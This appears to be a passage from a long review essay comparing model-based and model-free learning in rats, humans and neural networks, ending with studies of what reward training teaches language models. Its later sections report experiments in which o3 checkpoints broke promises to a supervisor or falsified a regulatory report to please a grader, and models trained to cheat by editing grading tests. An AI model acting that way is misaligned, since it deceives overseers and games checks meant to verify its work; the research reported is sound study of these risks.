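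The scans did not fit the merged view either. Pool and colleagues looked for areas that tracked reward prediction errors, which model-free algorithms use, and areas that tracked state prediction errors, which measure how unexpected an event is regardless of its value. Devaluation changed activity in one area of the first kind, which included part of the ventral striatum, although one would expect it to leave all such areas unaffected. It had no clear effect on two other areas of that kind or on the areas that tracked state prediction errors.

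Pool and colleagues also analysed predictions of taste and predictions of location separately. Devaluation affected one of the four areas that carried information about taste, and none of those that carried information about location. This would explain why only some predictions about an outcome depend on its value. However, they used a lenient threshold to choose the areas, and they call for more evidence.

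*Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning* (Prévost, McNamee and colleagues, 2013) describes a different kind of model. Nineteen people saw pairs of images while a tube delivered liquids to their mouths. In one session, one image predicted blackcurrant juice and the other a neutral liquid. In another, salty tea replaced the juice. After at least 16 trials, the two images swapped liquids without warning.

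Suppose that juice is worth 1 and follows image A on 60% of trials, so A is worth 0.6. Image B predicts the neutral liquid and is worth 0. Then the neutral liquid follows A for the first time. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers A's value to 0.54 and leaves B at 0. A learner that knows the images swap outcomes can infer that A is now worth 0 and B is worth 0.6, even though juice has not yet followed B.

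An algorithm with this knowledge predicted people's reaction times better than the model-free algorithms did. It also better explained activity in the amygdala, a brain region important for Pavlovian learning. But the experimenters had told participants that the images could swap, so the result does not show that people would discover this rule from experience. Prévost and colleagues also found weak signs of model-free values in the amygdala and did not rule out a role for them.

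Their model represents the hidden fact of which way round the images currently are. Akam and colleagues did not count a learner with similar knowledge as model-based. The salt experiment instead concerns whether a signal predicts a particular outcome that the animal can revalue. Both studies are evidence against simple cached values, but they do not show that the same process produced both results.

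### Innate circuits instead of a search

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains the salt experiment without a search through a model. He proposes that the brain learns many specific predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to arrive, and a separate general prediction of how well things are going. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these predictions and respond according to innate rules. One such rule makes an animal that is short of salt approach when it expects salt. On this account, the injection changes how the innate circuits respond to the rat's prediction of salt, but not the prediction itself.

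Byrnes also proposes an explanation for why the rats did not need incentive learning. On this account, specific predictions about the body fade quickly when there are delays or distractions before the outcome. The general prediction reaches further back, but it depends on experience of what an outcome is worth in each bodily state. The rats' lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. In Balleine's experiments on incentive learning, pressing the lever was further from the food than pushing the magazine flap, which would explain why only flap pushing adjusted to hunger immediately.

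Anthony Dickinson's holiday in Sicily provides a human example. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he still wanted watermelon and set out to find more, and he did not feel nauseous until he got close to the stalls.

Dayan and Berridge suggest a different explanation for the contrast between signals and actions. A Pavlovian prediction need not include how reliably an action produces an outcome, so it may be less uncertain than an instrumental one. If the brain follows whichever system is more certain, a model could control a Pavlovian response where a cached value would control an action.

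Byrnes goes further and questions both distinctions. An animal may use the same processes whether or not food depends on its response, although the difference matters a great deal to the person designing the experiment. Suppose a rat finds an empty box at the end of an alley, and an experimenter later puts the rat directly into the same box, now full of food. The next time the rat is in the alley, it runs quickly to the box. Psychologists have treated this as an effect of Pavlovian learning, because running had not yet earned the rat any food. Byrnes thinks the rat is simply going where it expects food.

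The objection to "model-based" and "model-free" is that these programmers' categories group the wrong things together. An innate rule about salt and a plan worked out from experience can both count as model-based, though they have different origins and probably depend on different parts of the brain. Habits are classed as model-free and plans as model-based, even though Byrnes thinks both draw on the same learned model of the world in the cortex.

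This criticism is a reason not to assume that each type of contingency has its own process in the brain. The contingency still matters, since a pigeon on an omission schedule loses food by pecking. Byrnes's own division between specific and general predictions also roughly matches the one between Pavlovian and instrumental learning.

Byrnes's account is close to stimulus substitution, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as a model. But experiments could distinguish an innate reaction to an immediate prediction from a more flexible calculation by putting a delay, or a second signal, between the lever and the salt. On Byrnes's account, the lever should soon stop attracting rats that have just become short of salt, whereas a rat that can link several predicted events should still approach it. Dayan and Berridge leave open how far ahead Pavlovian predictions reach, so a failure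 to approach would limit their theory without refuting it.

Dayan and Berridge suggest another test, interfering with the connections from the prefrontal cortex to the dopamine cells. If those connections carry the model's predictions, the rats' response should no longer change immediately when they need salt. If innate circuits below the cortex produce the change, it should still occur.

Byrnes also suggests that the rats may have already learned that salt is good when they need it, which would undermine both explanations. They may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while growing up, and their ordinary food may have tasted slightly salty. They could then have applied what they learned to a much stronger solution. Raising rats with tight control over their salt intake would test whether they can value salt without any such experience.

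## Networks trained without a model that learn to plan, 2016 to 2026

Developers choose the algorithm that trains an artificial network, whereas researchers have to infer how an animal learns by studying its behaviour and brain. Experiments since 2016 suggest that even a model-free algorithm can train a network to plan.

### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient algorithms apply the idea behind the actor–critic design to networks with many weights. If *θ* stands for all the network's weights, and *π*(*a* | *s*) for the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*, the weights change after each action as follows:

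*θ* ← *θ* + *αδ* ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*)

The term ∇log *π*(*a* | *s*) is the direction of weight change that makes the chosen action more likely. As in the actor–critic, *α* sets the size of the change and *δ* is the critic's prediction error. An action becomes more likely if its result was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse.

Suppose a network has a single weight, *θ*, which starts at 0. The network presses a lever with probability σ(*θ*), which is initially one half. It presses and receives a reward of 1. The critic had predicted 0.5, so *δ* is 0.5. The gradient is also 0.5, so if *α* is 1, the weight rises by 0.25 and the probability of pressing rises to about 56%. Without the reward, the probability would have fallen to about 44%.

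The update requires a state, an action, a reward and a prediction of reward. It does not predict the next state, so the algorithm is model-free. But the equation does not specify how the network computes action probabilities from a state. A network could link each state directly to an action, or it could work out where several actions would lead and favour the best. If working this out earns more reward, the updates will tend to strengthen the weights that make it possible. "Model-free" therefore describes the training algorithm, and researchers need separate evidence to determine whether the trained network uses a model.

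### Learning with fixed weights

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a policy-gradient algorithm to train recurrent networks on long series of related problems. A recurrent network carries some of its activity from one moment to the next, so it can retain information about recent events without changing its weights. At each step, the networks received their last action and the resulting reward as input. When training ended, the researchers fixed the weights and gave the networks new problems.

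In one series, each problem offered two options with unknown chances of reward. After 20,000 problems of 100 trials each, the networks had learned to try both options and settle on the better one. They lost less reward than two standard algorithms for such problems, though more than the best possible strategy. The training algorithm was no longer running, so the networks could learn within a new problem only through changes in their activity. Networks that received no information about their rewards performed at chance.

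In another series of problems, each five trials long, one of ten options gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh option never gave more than 1, but the exact amount indicated which option gave 5. The network learned to choose the eleventh option first and then the option that gave 5, sacrificing some immediate reward for information.

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on a version of the two-step task. The probabilities of common and rare transitions stayed the same, but the second-stage screen more likely to give a reward changed from one problem to the next. With its weights fixed, the network tended to switch its first choice after a rare transition led to a reward, as a planner would.

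In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick proposed that brains learn in a similar way. In their theory, dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex by a model-free algorithm, and the activity of the trained cortex then carries out a second, faster kind of learning. One simulation copied an experiment that Harlow published in 1949. Monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and after six trials two new objects replaced them. With enough practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with each new pair to learn which object to choose. Of 50 networks trained on a version with photographs, 14 reached the highest performance level. They too needed only one trial per pair, even though the photographs were new and the networks' weights no longer changed.

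The 2018 version of the two-step task allowed the better screen to change at any time. The network again behaved like a planner, and its choices reflected several past trials, which rules out the simplest of the strategies that Akam and colleagues had described as imitating planning. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's prediction errors with those of a model-based and a model-free learner given the same sequence of trials. The model-based learner's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors, while the part of the model-free learner's errors that did not overlap with them accounted for almost none.

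This may explain why prediction errors in the human striatum partly reflect model-based predictions. The trained network makes the prediction used to calculate the error, so whatever the network has learned about the task affects the signal that trains it. The same simulation method reproduced a finding from an experiment with monkeys in which only one of two targets earned juice at any time. After the monkeys found that one target had changed, their dopamine cells immediately responded differently to the other target, before the monkeys had experienced its new value.

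Neither two-step experiment proves that the networks planned. The transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training, so a network could learn to infer which screen was currently better and then follow a fixed rule, the most sophisticated strategy that Akam and colleagues had simulated. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they suspected their network worked this way. The prediction errors measured in 2018 do not show whether the network planned, because the model-based learner in that comparison also kept track of which screen was better. A learner with a fixed rule would probably come to expect much the same rewards.

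The experiments do establish that the trained network learned differently from the algorithm that trained it. In one simulation, the training algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005. The learning rate that best described the trained network's choices was thousands of times higher, and it rose further when the chances of reward changed quickly.

### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid of walls and open squares until each box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers often use the game to study planning because a good move depends on what has to happen many moves later.

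In 2019 Guez and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on Sokoban. The network's layers of memory units were arranged in the same grid as the board, and it could carry out several rounds of internal computation before each move. With more rounds, it played better and coped better with new puzzles, and it rivalled networks whose designers had built in a planning procedure. It also solved more puzzles when given extra time before its first move. This looked like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same results.

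Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of this type. They trained it for 250 million moves on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. They counted it as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by these sequences when choosing its moves.

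They guessed that a planning network would represent, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. They tested this with linear probes, which make a prediction by multiplying each of some of a network's internal numbers by a weight and adding up the results. Each of the main probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square to predict up, down, left, right or never.

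The probes predicted the player's moves and the boxes' paths far better than similar probes given only the board. This comparison helps rule out the possibility that the probes computed the answers themselves. Combining the predictions for all the squares usually produced connected routes from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues also saw these routes develop before the network moved. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once. In some examples, a longer route replaced one that had run into an obstacle, or two boxes swapped targets. When the experimenters kept the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network has plans.

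A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the experimenters tested whether changing the plans would change what the network did. They built puzzles with a short route and a longer one that the network normally ignored. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The routes were for the player in some puzzles and for a box in others. An attempt succeeded only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, the experimenters repeated the test with random patterns of similar strength.

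| Where the experimenters changed the activity | Player takes the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box takes the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 puzzles of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs. Results varied widely between random patterns, so the comparison is less precise than the averages suggest. Even so, the probes' patterns worked much better than the random ones in every layer. The changes also altered the rest of the plan. The probes then showed a new route, which the player or box went on to follow.

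The plans appeared during training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues checked the network after every million moves for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read its plans, the more the number of puzzles it solved rose when it had to wait five steps before moving.

This is much stronger evidence of planning than the two-step results because it does not depend on behaviour alone. If the player had only learned rules linking each board to a move, there would be no reason to expect a readable route many moves ahead, or that editing the route would redirect the player.

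It is less clear how many other networks plan. The Sokoban network's grid layout suits a game where each square affects only its neighbours, and its repeated rounds of computation suit a gradual search. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without this recurrent design, and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

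### Language models and the two-step task

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in large amounts of text. This stage involves no reward, so it is neither model-free nor model-based in the reinforcement-learning sense. But like the recurrent networks, a language model can learn during a task while its weights stay fixed. Researchers describe the task in text and add the result of each choice before asking for the next choice.

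In 2023 Binz and Schulz reported that OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 showed signs of model-based learning in the two-step task. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave 35 language models the same task, along with six other psychology experiments, and scored how model-based each one's choices were. Models with more parameters scored higher, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person. Neither the amount of training text nor extra training on code made a clear difference.

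The scores also depended on the instructions. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked five of the models to break the problem into smaller steps before answering, which raised their scores by 65% on average. Asking them to identify the general principles first raised the scores by 119%. As with people, a low score may therefore mean that a learner misunderstood the task, not that it cannot plan.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models date from 2023 or earlier. Like other two-step scores, they do not prove that a learner plans. Language models may also have an advantage because their training text probably included descriptions of this well-known task and of how a model-based learner behaves in it. Generating new rewards for each test would not remove this advantage.

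### Prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3. They first gave it a simpler task with two steps. Going left or right led to an "apple" or an "orange" state, and a second choice there earned a reward. The same choices always had the same results. Over 30 rounds, the first seven of which used random choices, Llama did better than chance and often found the best sequence. The eight-billion-parameter version did not.

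The experimenters compared Llama's choices with three simple learners. A learner that used temporal-difference errors to estimate total future reward fitted best, slightly ahead of one that considered only the next reward. A learner that repeated its most frequent past choice fitted worse than random guessing, so Llama was not relying on repetition alone. None of the three learners planned, and the task had no rare transitions, so it lacked the trials on which model-free and model-based learners would disagree.

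Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for prediction errors inside Llama. These are small networks that learn to represent another network's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of their simulated learner. Its activity also jumped when a choice unexpectedly led to a different state or reward. Switching the feature off made Llama earn less and behave less like the simulated learner.

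In a second task, Llama predicted the next moves of a simulated learner navigating a grid from a text record of its earlier moves. The predictions were better when the text included the true rewards rather than random ones. Switching off four features that closely tracked the learner's prediction errors made Llama's predictions worse, while switching off unrelated features made little difference.

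The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 named places, which formed three groups with few links between them, and predicted each next place. About four places could follow each one, so even perfect knowledge of the links would give only about 25% accuracy. Llama reached this level after roughly 100 moves. Its internal features correlated more strongly with a successor representation, which stores how often each place is likely to come up later, than with a table of direct links (0.62 against 0.49 for the best features). Switching off the feature that best tracked the error used to learn the successor representation lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

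Taken at face value, these findings are the reverse of the Sokoban result, in which training on reward produced a network that plans. Here, training on text produced a network with signals like those of a model-free algorithm. In both cases, the label for the training algorithm is a poor guide to what the network learned to compute.

However, the match is only partial. The experimenters chose the best of many features, which tends to inflate correlations, and trained separate autoencoders for each task. Switching a feature off shows that Llama uses it, but not that it does so to update a value as the equation describes. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how Llama computes these signals and that other language models may work differently.

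### What counts as having a model

Some of the disagreement about these experiments comes from the word "model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", propose a definition that experimenters can test. Suppose a network controls a robot vacuum cleaner and sees a living room through a camera. If *w* is the true state of the room, *z*(*w*) is the network's internal activity when it sees the room, and *m*(*w*) is a simplified description, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, the network contains this description if there is a simple function *g* for which

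*g*(*z*(*w*)) = *m*(*w*)

at least approximately. The function has to be simple, like a linear probe, because a complicated one could do the work itself.

Li and colleagues add further conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is learned only if an equally simple function could not compute the same description directly from the network's input. It is emergent only if such a function could not compute it from the output, since otherwise the task itself would have required the description. It is causal if changing it has a predictable effect on what the network does. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in product reviews, in which one artificial neuron tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing that neuron at one value made the network write favourable text, and fixing it at another made it write unfavourable text.

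The Sokoban network comes close to meeting all these conditions. Simple probes could read its plans better from the network than from the board, the next move alone does not reveal the paths of four boxes, and changing the plans changed the moves. But the plans describe what the player is going to do, while the definition concerns the present state of the world. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work. A network could therefore have a world model in their sense without ever planning, like the two-step learner that only infers which screen is better.

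They also refuse to infer a world model from good behaviour alone, since a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a long list of past moves. Richens and colleagues took the opposite approach in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). They proved that, under certain assumptions, an observer who sees an agent's choices for enough different goals can work out how likely each of its actions is to lead to each state.

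Suppose pressing a lever yields a pellet 80% of the time, and an agent must commit to one of two goals for the next ten presses, getting at most *k* pellets or getting more than *k*. If *k* is 7, a capable agent should choose "more than 7", which has a 68% chance of success. If *k* is 8, it should choose "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. An observer can infer from the point where its choice changes that the probability is about 0.8, without looking inside the agent.

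The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, the rules do not change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also accept any goal from a large set, including goals with many steps, and achieve each one nearly as often as the best possible agent would. The estimates become more accurate as the goals get longer and the agent fails less often. The theorem gives no such guarantee for an agent that pursues only one-step goals.

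These are demanding assumptions. The Sokoban network and the recurrent networks each pursued one kind of goal, so the theorem does not imply that they had models. The theorem also concerns what an observer can work out from an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and state in a table would satisfy the theorem without planning. The theorem does imply that a general agent trained without a model still has information about what its actions do.

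### A value function in Crafter

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for a world model in the part of a network that predicts reward. Their agent used a policy-gradient algorithm to learn to play Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players collect materials, make tools, eat, drink and avoid danger. The agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it achieved each of 22 goals, such as collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell.

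After the agent had trained for 10 billion steps, the experimenters edited single features of a game state and recorded how the critic's predicted reward changed. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. If the critic had only linked diamonds with reward, adding a diamond should raise its prediction with or without the pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 states, the prediction was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. The critic also predicted more reward beside a ripe plant, which the agent could eat, than beside an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

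The critic's predictions also depended on the agent's needs. In 82% of states, visible water changed the prediction most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health, and the result for food was similar.

A cached value could explain all these results, although Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has an implicit world model. The critic receives a description of the whole visible scene, including the agent's tools, health and thirst. It can therefore learn one value for a diamond with a pickaxe and another for a diamond without one, just as it could learn different values for two rooms. Nobody tested whether it predicts what happens next. The critic's values also didn't consistently reflect the game's rules. It usually gave a lower value to stone when the agent had the wooden pickaxe needed to collect it, apparently because owning more tools meant that fewer rewards remained.

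The experimenters tested only one training run, and took the states for the diamond, iron and plant tests from moments just before the agent succeeded. A more basic problem is that the agent had often been thirsty near water during training, so it had many chances to learn what water was worth when it was thirsty. The rats in the salt experiment approached the lever with a need they had probably never felt before. A comparable test of a network would have to give it a need or a combination of circumstances that never occurred in its training.

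## What reward training teaches language models, 2020 to 2026

Developers train most language models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example responses, such as the steps someone took to complete a task. In reward training, the model writes its own responses and a grader scores them. The grader may be another model or a program that checks the answer.

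The stages of a language model's training differ in whether the model's output affects what happens next, which is also how Pavlovian and instrumental training differ. But we can't tell just from how a model was trained whether its actions are habitual or goal-directed, or whether it plans.

### The contingency at each stage

Pretraining uses text that exists before training starts, which *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls "passive data". If a sentence reads "the rat pressed the lever and got a pellet", the word "pellet" comes last whatever the model predicted. As in a Pavlovian experiment, earlier events signal a later one, and the learner's response has no effect on whether the later one occurs. Supervised fine-tuning has the same contingency, since the example responses also exist in advance.

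In reward training, the score depends on what the model writes, so the contingency is instrumental. If the model writes a program that passes the grader's tests, it gets a high score, and a policy-gradient update makes that response more likely. The contingency is instrumental only while the score depends on the response. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training, which uses the same algorithm but gives rewards that do not indicate whether a response is correct, so the model cannot get a higher reward by answering correctly.

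The contingency affects how much a model can learn from one example. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time. In pretraining, the text contains the right answer, so every example makes that answer more likely. In reward training, the grader can reward the right answer only when the model produces it, about once in 100 attempts.

Language model training differs from Pavlovian learning in how it affects the response. Pavlov's training changed what a dog expected, and the expectation triggered salivation, a response the dog already had. Nothing corrected how the dog salivated, and pairing a bell with meat does not teach a dog to bark once for meat and twice for bread. A language model's output is itself the prediction, and training corrects it directly, so the model can learn to produce any sequence of tokens.

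The next token also differs from food because its value does not depend on any need. Rats found a disgusting taste attractive when they were short of salt, but pretraining has no equivalent shortage. A language model's outputs acquire consequences later, when people use it. The system then picks a token from the model's prediction and adds it to the text, where it influences everything that follows. If the model controls a web browser, the token may trigger a purchase.

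*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a method that is harder to classify. The model reasons about a passage from the training text, predicts the next token and gets a reward if the prediction is right. The contingency is Pavlovian if the outcome is the next token, which does not depend on the model's prediction, and instrumental if the outcome is the reward, which does. Ordinary pretraining compares the probabilities the model gave to all possible tokens with the token that came next. It could be argued that this is instrumental too, because the size of the error depends on the model's output, but ordinary pretraining does not score an output that the model has chosen.

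### Identical models with and without control

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested whether it matters that rewards depend on a model's answers. The design comes from an experiment on pairs of dogs. One dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks but could not stop them. The next day, most of the partners failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping over a barrier.

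Schulz used pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. In the first experiment, each copy played a game in which it answered A or B twice. One copy had a 90% chance of a reward if it answered B and then A, and a 10% chance otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned new versions of the game with different answer tokens. The copy that had controlled its rewards learned faster in all eight pairs.

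The difference arose mostly because control helped, not because its absence did harm. Copies that had received no rewards in the first game learned about as fast as those with uncontrollable rewards. But the copies with control had also practised different answers, giving the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, compared with 634 for their partners with uncontrollable rewards. When Schulz trained further copies to reproduce the practised answers without the rewards, they gained most of the advantage.

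The second experiment removed this difference by training both copies on the same answers, which Schulz had written in advance. Both copies received two rewards for every eight plays, but one copy's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's followed randomly chosen plays. The copies then learned a new task with three answers in a row. In all 16 pairs, the copy with consistent rewards learned faster. During early training, its probability of getting the whole sequence right rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points more than the other copy's.

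Schulz describes this copy as having control, because its rewards depended on the answers it carried out. The arrangement is not clearly instrumental by the definition that applies to a rat pressing a lever, since neither copy could have changed its rewards by preferring a different answer. Schulz also leaves open whether the advantage requires rewards that depend on the answers, or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would produce it. Both experiments measured how fast the copies learned later, so they do not show whether either copy had stored what its answers led to.

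### "Trained without a model, so it has only habits"

AI researchers still commonly pair habits with model-free learning. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe this pairing as typical of computational accounts of behaviour, but their own system, which simulates people's daily behaviour, does not follow it. The system's habits are links between cues and actions. Each link has a strength but no estimate of reward, much like the value-free habits that Miller and colleagues proposed.

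The Sokoban network learned to plan although a model-free algorithm trained it, so the usual pairing of model-free learning with habits does not always hold. A language model trained by policy gradients is therefore not necessarily limited to habits.

A lack of planning also does not show that a model has habits. A program that always picks the first option on a list does not plan, but it did not learn this behaviour through reward or repetition. Researchers would still have to test for a habit, in either sense of the word.

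### "Trained to predict, so it does not know what actions do"

A language model trained only to predict text can learn which actions produce which outcomes, because text is full of actions and their results. A model that predicts the end of "she turned the key and the chest" can do better if it has learned what keys do to chests. The contingency in this training is like a Pavlovian one, since the model's predictions never affect anything, but the resulting knowledge is still about actions and their outcomes. Bao and colleagues rely on such knowledge when they use a language model with fixed weights to predict the result of each action their simulated people might take.

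A goal-directed action also has to depend on this knowledge. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a language model's actions can match what it knows. The researchers gave models questions to answer with a search tool, then made the tool return unrelated paragraphs. In a separate copy of each conversation, they asked the model whether the latest result was useful. Every model whose judgements they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time.

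Most of the models kept searching even after five results in a row that they had judged useless. At that point, five of the seven models stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions. It got 114 of them right when the experimenters forced it to answer, but it answered only one when left alone.

Continuing to search could have been sensible, because in some versions of the experiment the tool started working again. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked some of the smaller models how likely they were to succeed by continuing or by answering immediately. The models mostly kept searching even when their own estimates favoured answering. Balleine and Dezfouli raise a similar possibility about rats, that an animal may fail to connect what it knows with what it wants. But the result does not show that the models had a habit of searching, because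 the experimenters did not reduce the value of a correct answer or vary how much the models had practised.

### "Flexible, so it plans or wants reward"

The opposite mistake is to infer planning from flexible behaviour alone. In the two-step task, a learner that follows a fixed rule about its recent results can look like a planner, and a language model might do the same. Saying that a model wants reward is an even stronger claim, because it requires the model to represent reward in some way.

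During reward training, the score changes the model's weights but usually does not appear in the text the model reads. Food plays much the same role in Thorndike's theory. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) credit Turner with the similar point that a model can consistently act in ways that earn high reward without reasoning about how it gets rewards, or even representing the concept of reward.

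But reward training could also produce a model that tries to work out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model would look the same as one that simply does the task. Their behaviour would differ if both models came to expect the grader to reward something else.

### Changing what a model expects the grader to reward

Højmark and colleagues tested this on checkpoints (saved versions) from the reward training of OpenAI's o3. The training was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

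To change these beliefs, they fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so that the copies could not simply imitate behaviour from the documents.

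The researchers had to change both preferences together because models in early experiments often inferred that other parties shared a preference when only one party's was described. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to please its users. Putting the grader and the leadership in conflict removed this ambiguity.

In the main test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task. It could keep its promise and fail, or break it and succeed. The researchers ran about 300 trials in each condition:

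| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 16 percentage points |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 78 percentage points |

In a second test, the model had to falsify a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences. The documents again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one.

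Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to test whether later checkpoints just respond more strongly to any document they train on. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in pairs, and measured each checkpoint's choices on 14 sets of programming tasks. Over the course of reward training, the models increasingly favoured the grader's style over the others. In pairs without the grader, the documents' effect changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader's style was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

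The researchers also tested two models that another organisation had trained with rewards until they learned to cheat by editing the tests that graded their programs. On short programming tasks, the documents shifted the original gpt-oss-120b towards the grader's preferred style by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

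### How this resembles revaluation

Højmark and colleagues' experiment resembles a revaluation test on rats in one important way, although they do not make the comparison. They changed what a model knew about the consequences of an action without letting it take the action and receive a score. A rat with only a stimulus–response association would not change its behaviour after this. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour, so its choice seems to have depended on information about what the grader would reward.

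But the new information was about which action would earn a high score, not how much a high score was worth. This is more like letting a rat know, while the levers are absent, that the other lever now delivers the pellets than like making the pellets repellent. A closer equivalent of devaluation would be to convince the model that scores no longer matter, then test whether it still tries to earn them.

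The researchers trained the beliefs into the model's weights, which also makes the result harder to interpret. They did this because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions or recognise that it was taking a test. But the weights also produce the model's actions, so training on the documents may have directly changed its tendency to be honest. Something like this apparently happened to the early checkpoint. Both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the original rate, probably because both made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two sets cancels out only the effects they share.

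Even if the model did respond to the new information, that would not prove it planned. Reward training might have taught it a general rule to do whatever the grader is said to reward, and following such a rule, though flexible, need not involve planning. The definition of reward-seeking also covers models that pursue approval either for its own sake or for some other purpose, so the experiment does not show what ultimate goal the late checkpoint had, if any.

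More training made the o3 checkpoints more sensitive to new information, but it made Adams's rats less sensitive to devaluation. This may be because the rats repeated one action for one food, while o3 trained on many tasks in which different responses earned high scores. Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what the grader rewards raises scores on nearly all such tasks, so further training should favour this strategy. A better comparison with overtraining would be a model rewarded thousands of times for the same response to the same prompt.

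The increase comes from a single training run. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither adequately explained the results.

### Actions that persist when the task changes

In another experiment, more training seems to have made models less flexible. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, fine-tuned seven models on records of tasks such as tidying a simulated house or shopping on a simulated website. They saved each model at several points during 800 updates. They then showed each saved version a moment from a recorded task, but replaced the instructions with those for a new task that made the next recorded action wrong. For example, the recorded shopper might select a blue product, while the new instructions ask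 for a red one.

The models received no feedback after their choice, so they could not learn from the result. In most cases, they chose the unsuitable action more often as fine-tuning went on. One model correctly restated its new task, which was to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Liu and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards instead of supervised fine-tuning, and it too came to choose the unsuitable action more often.

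The models also seemed to act on cues in their surroundings when they had no usable instructions. They received "xxxx" in place of a task and were told that they could ask for clarification. In the simulated house, GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81% of its responses. It acted 99.7% of the time when recent events suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a safe after carrying something to it, but only 29% of the time when they didn't.

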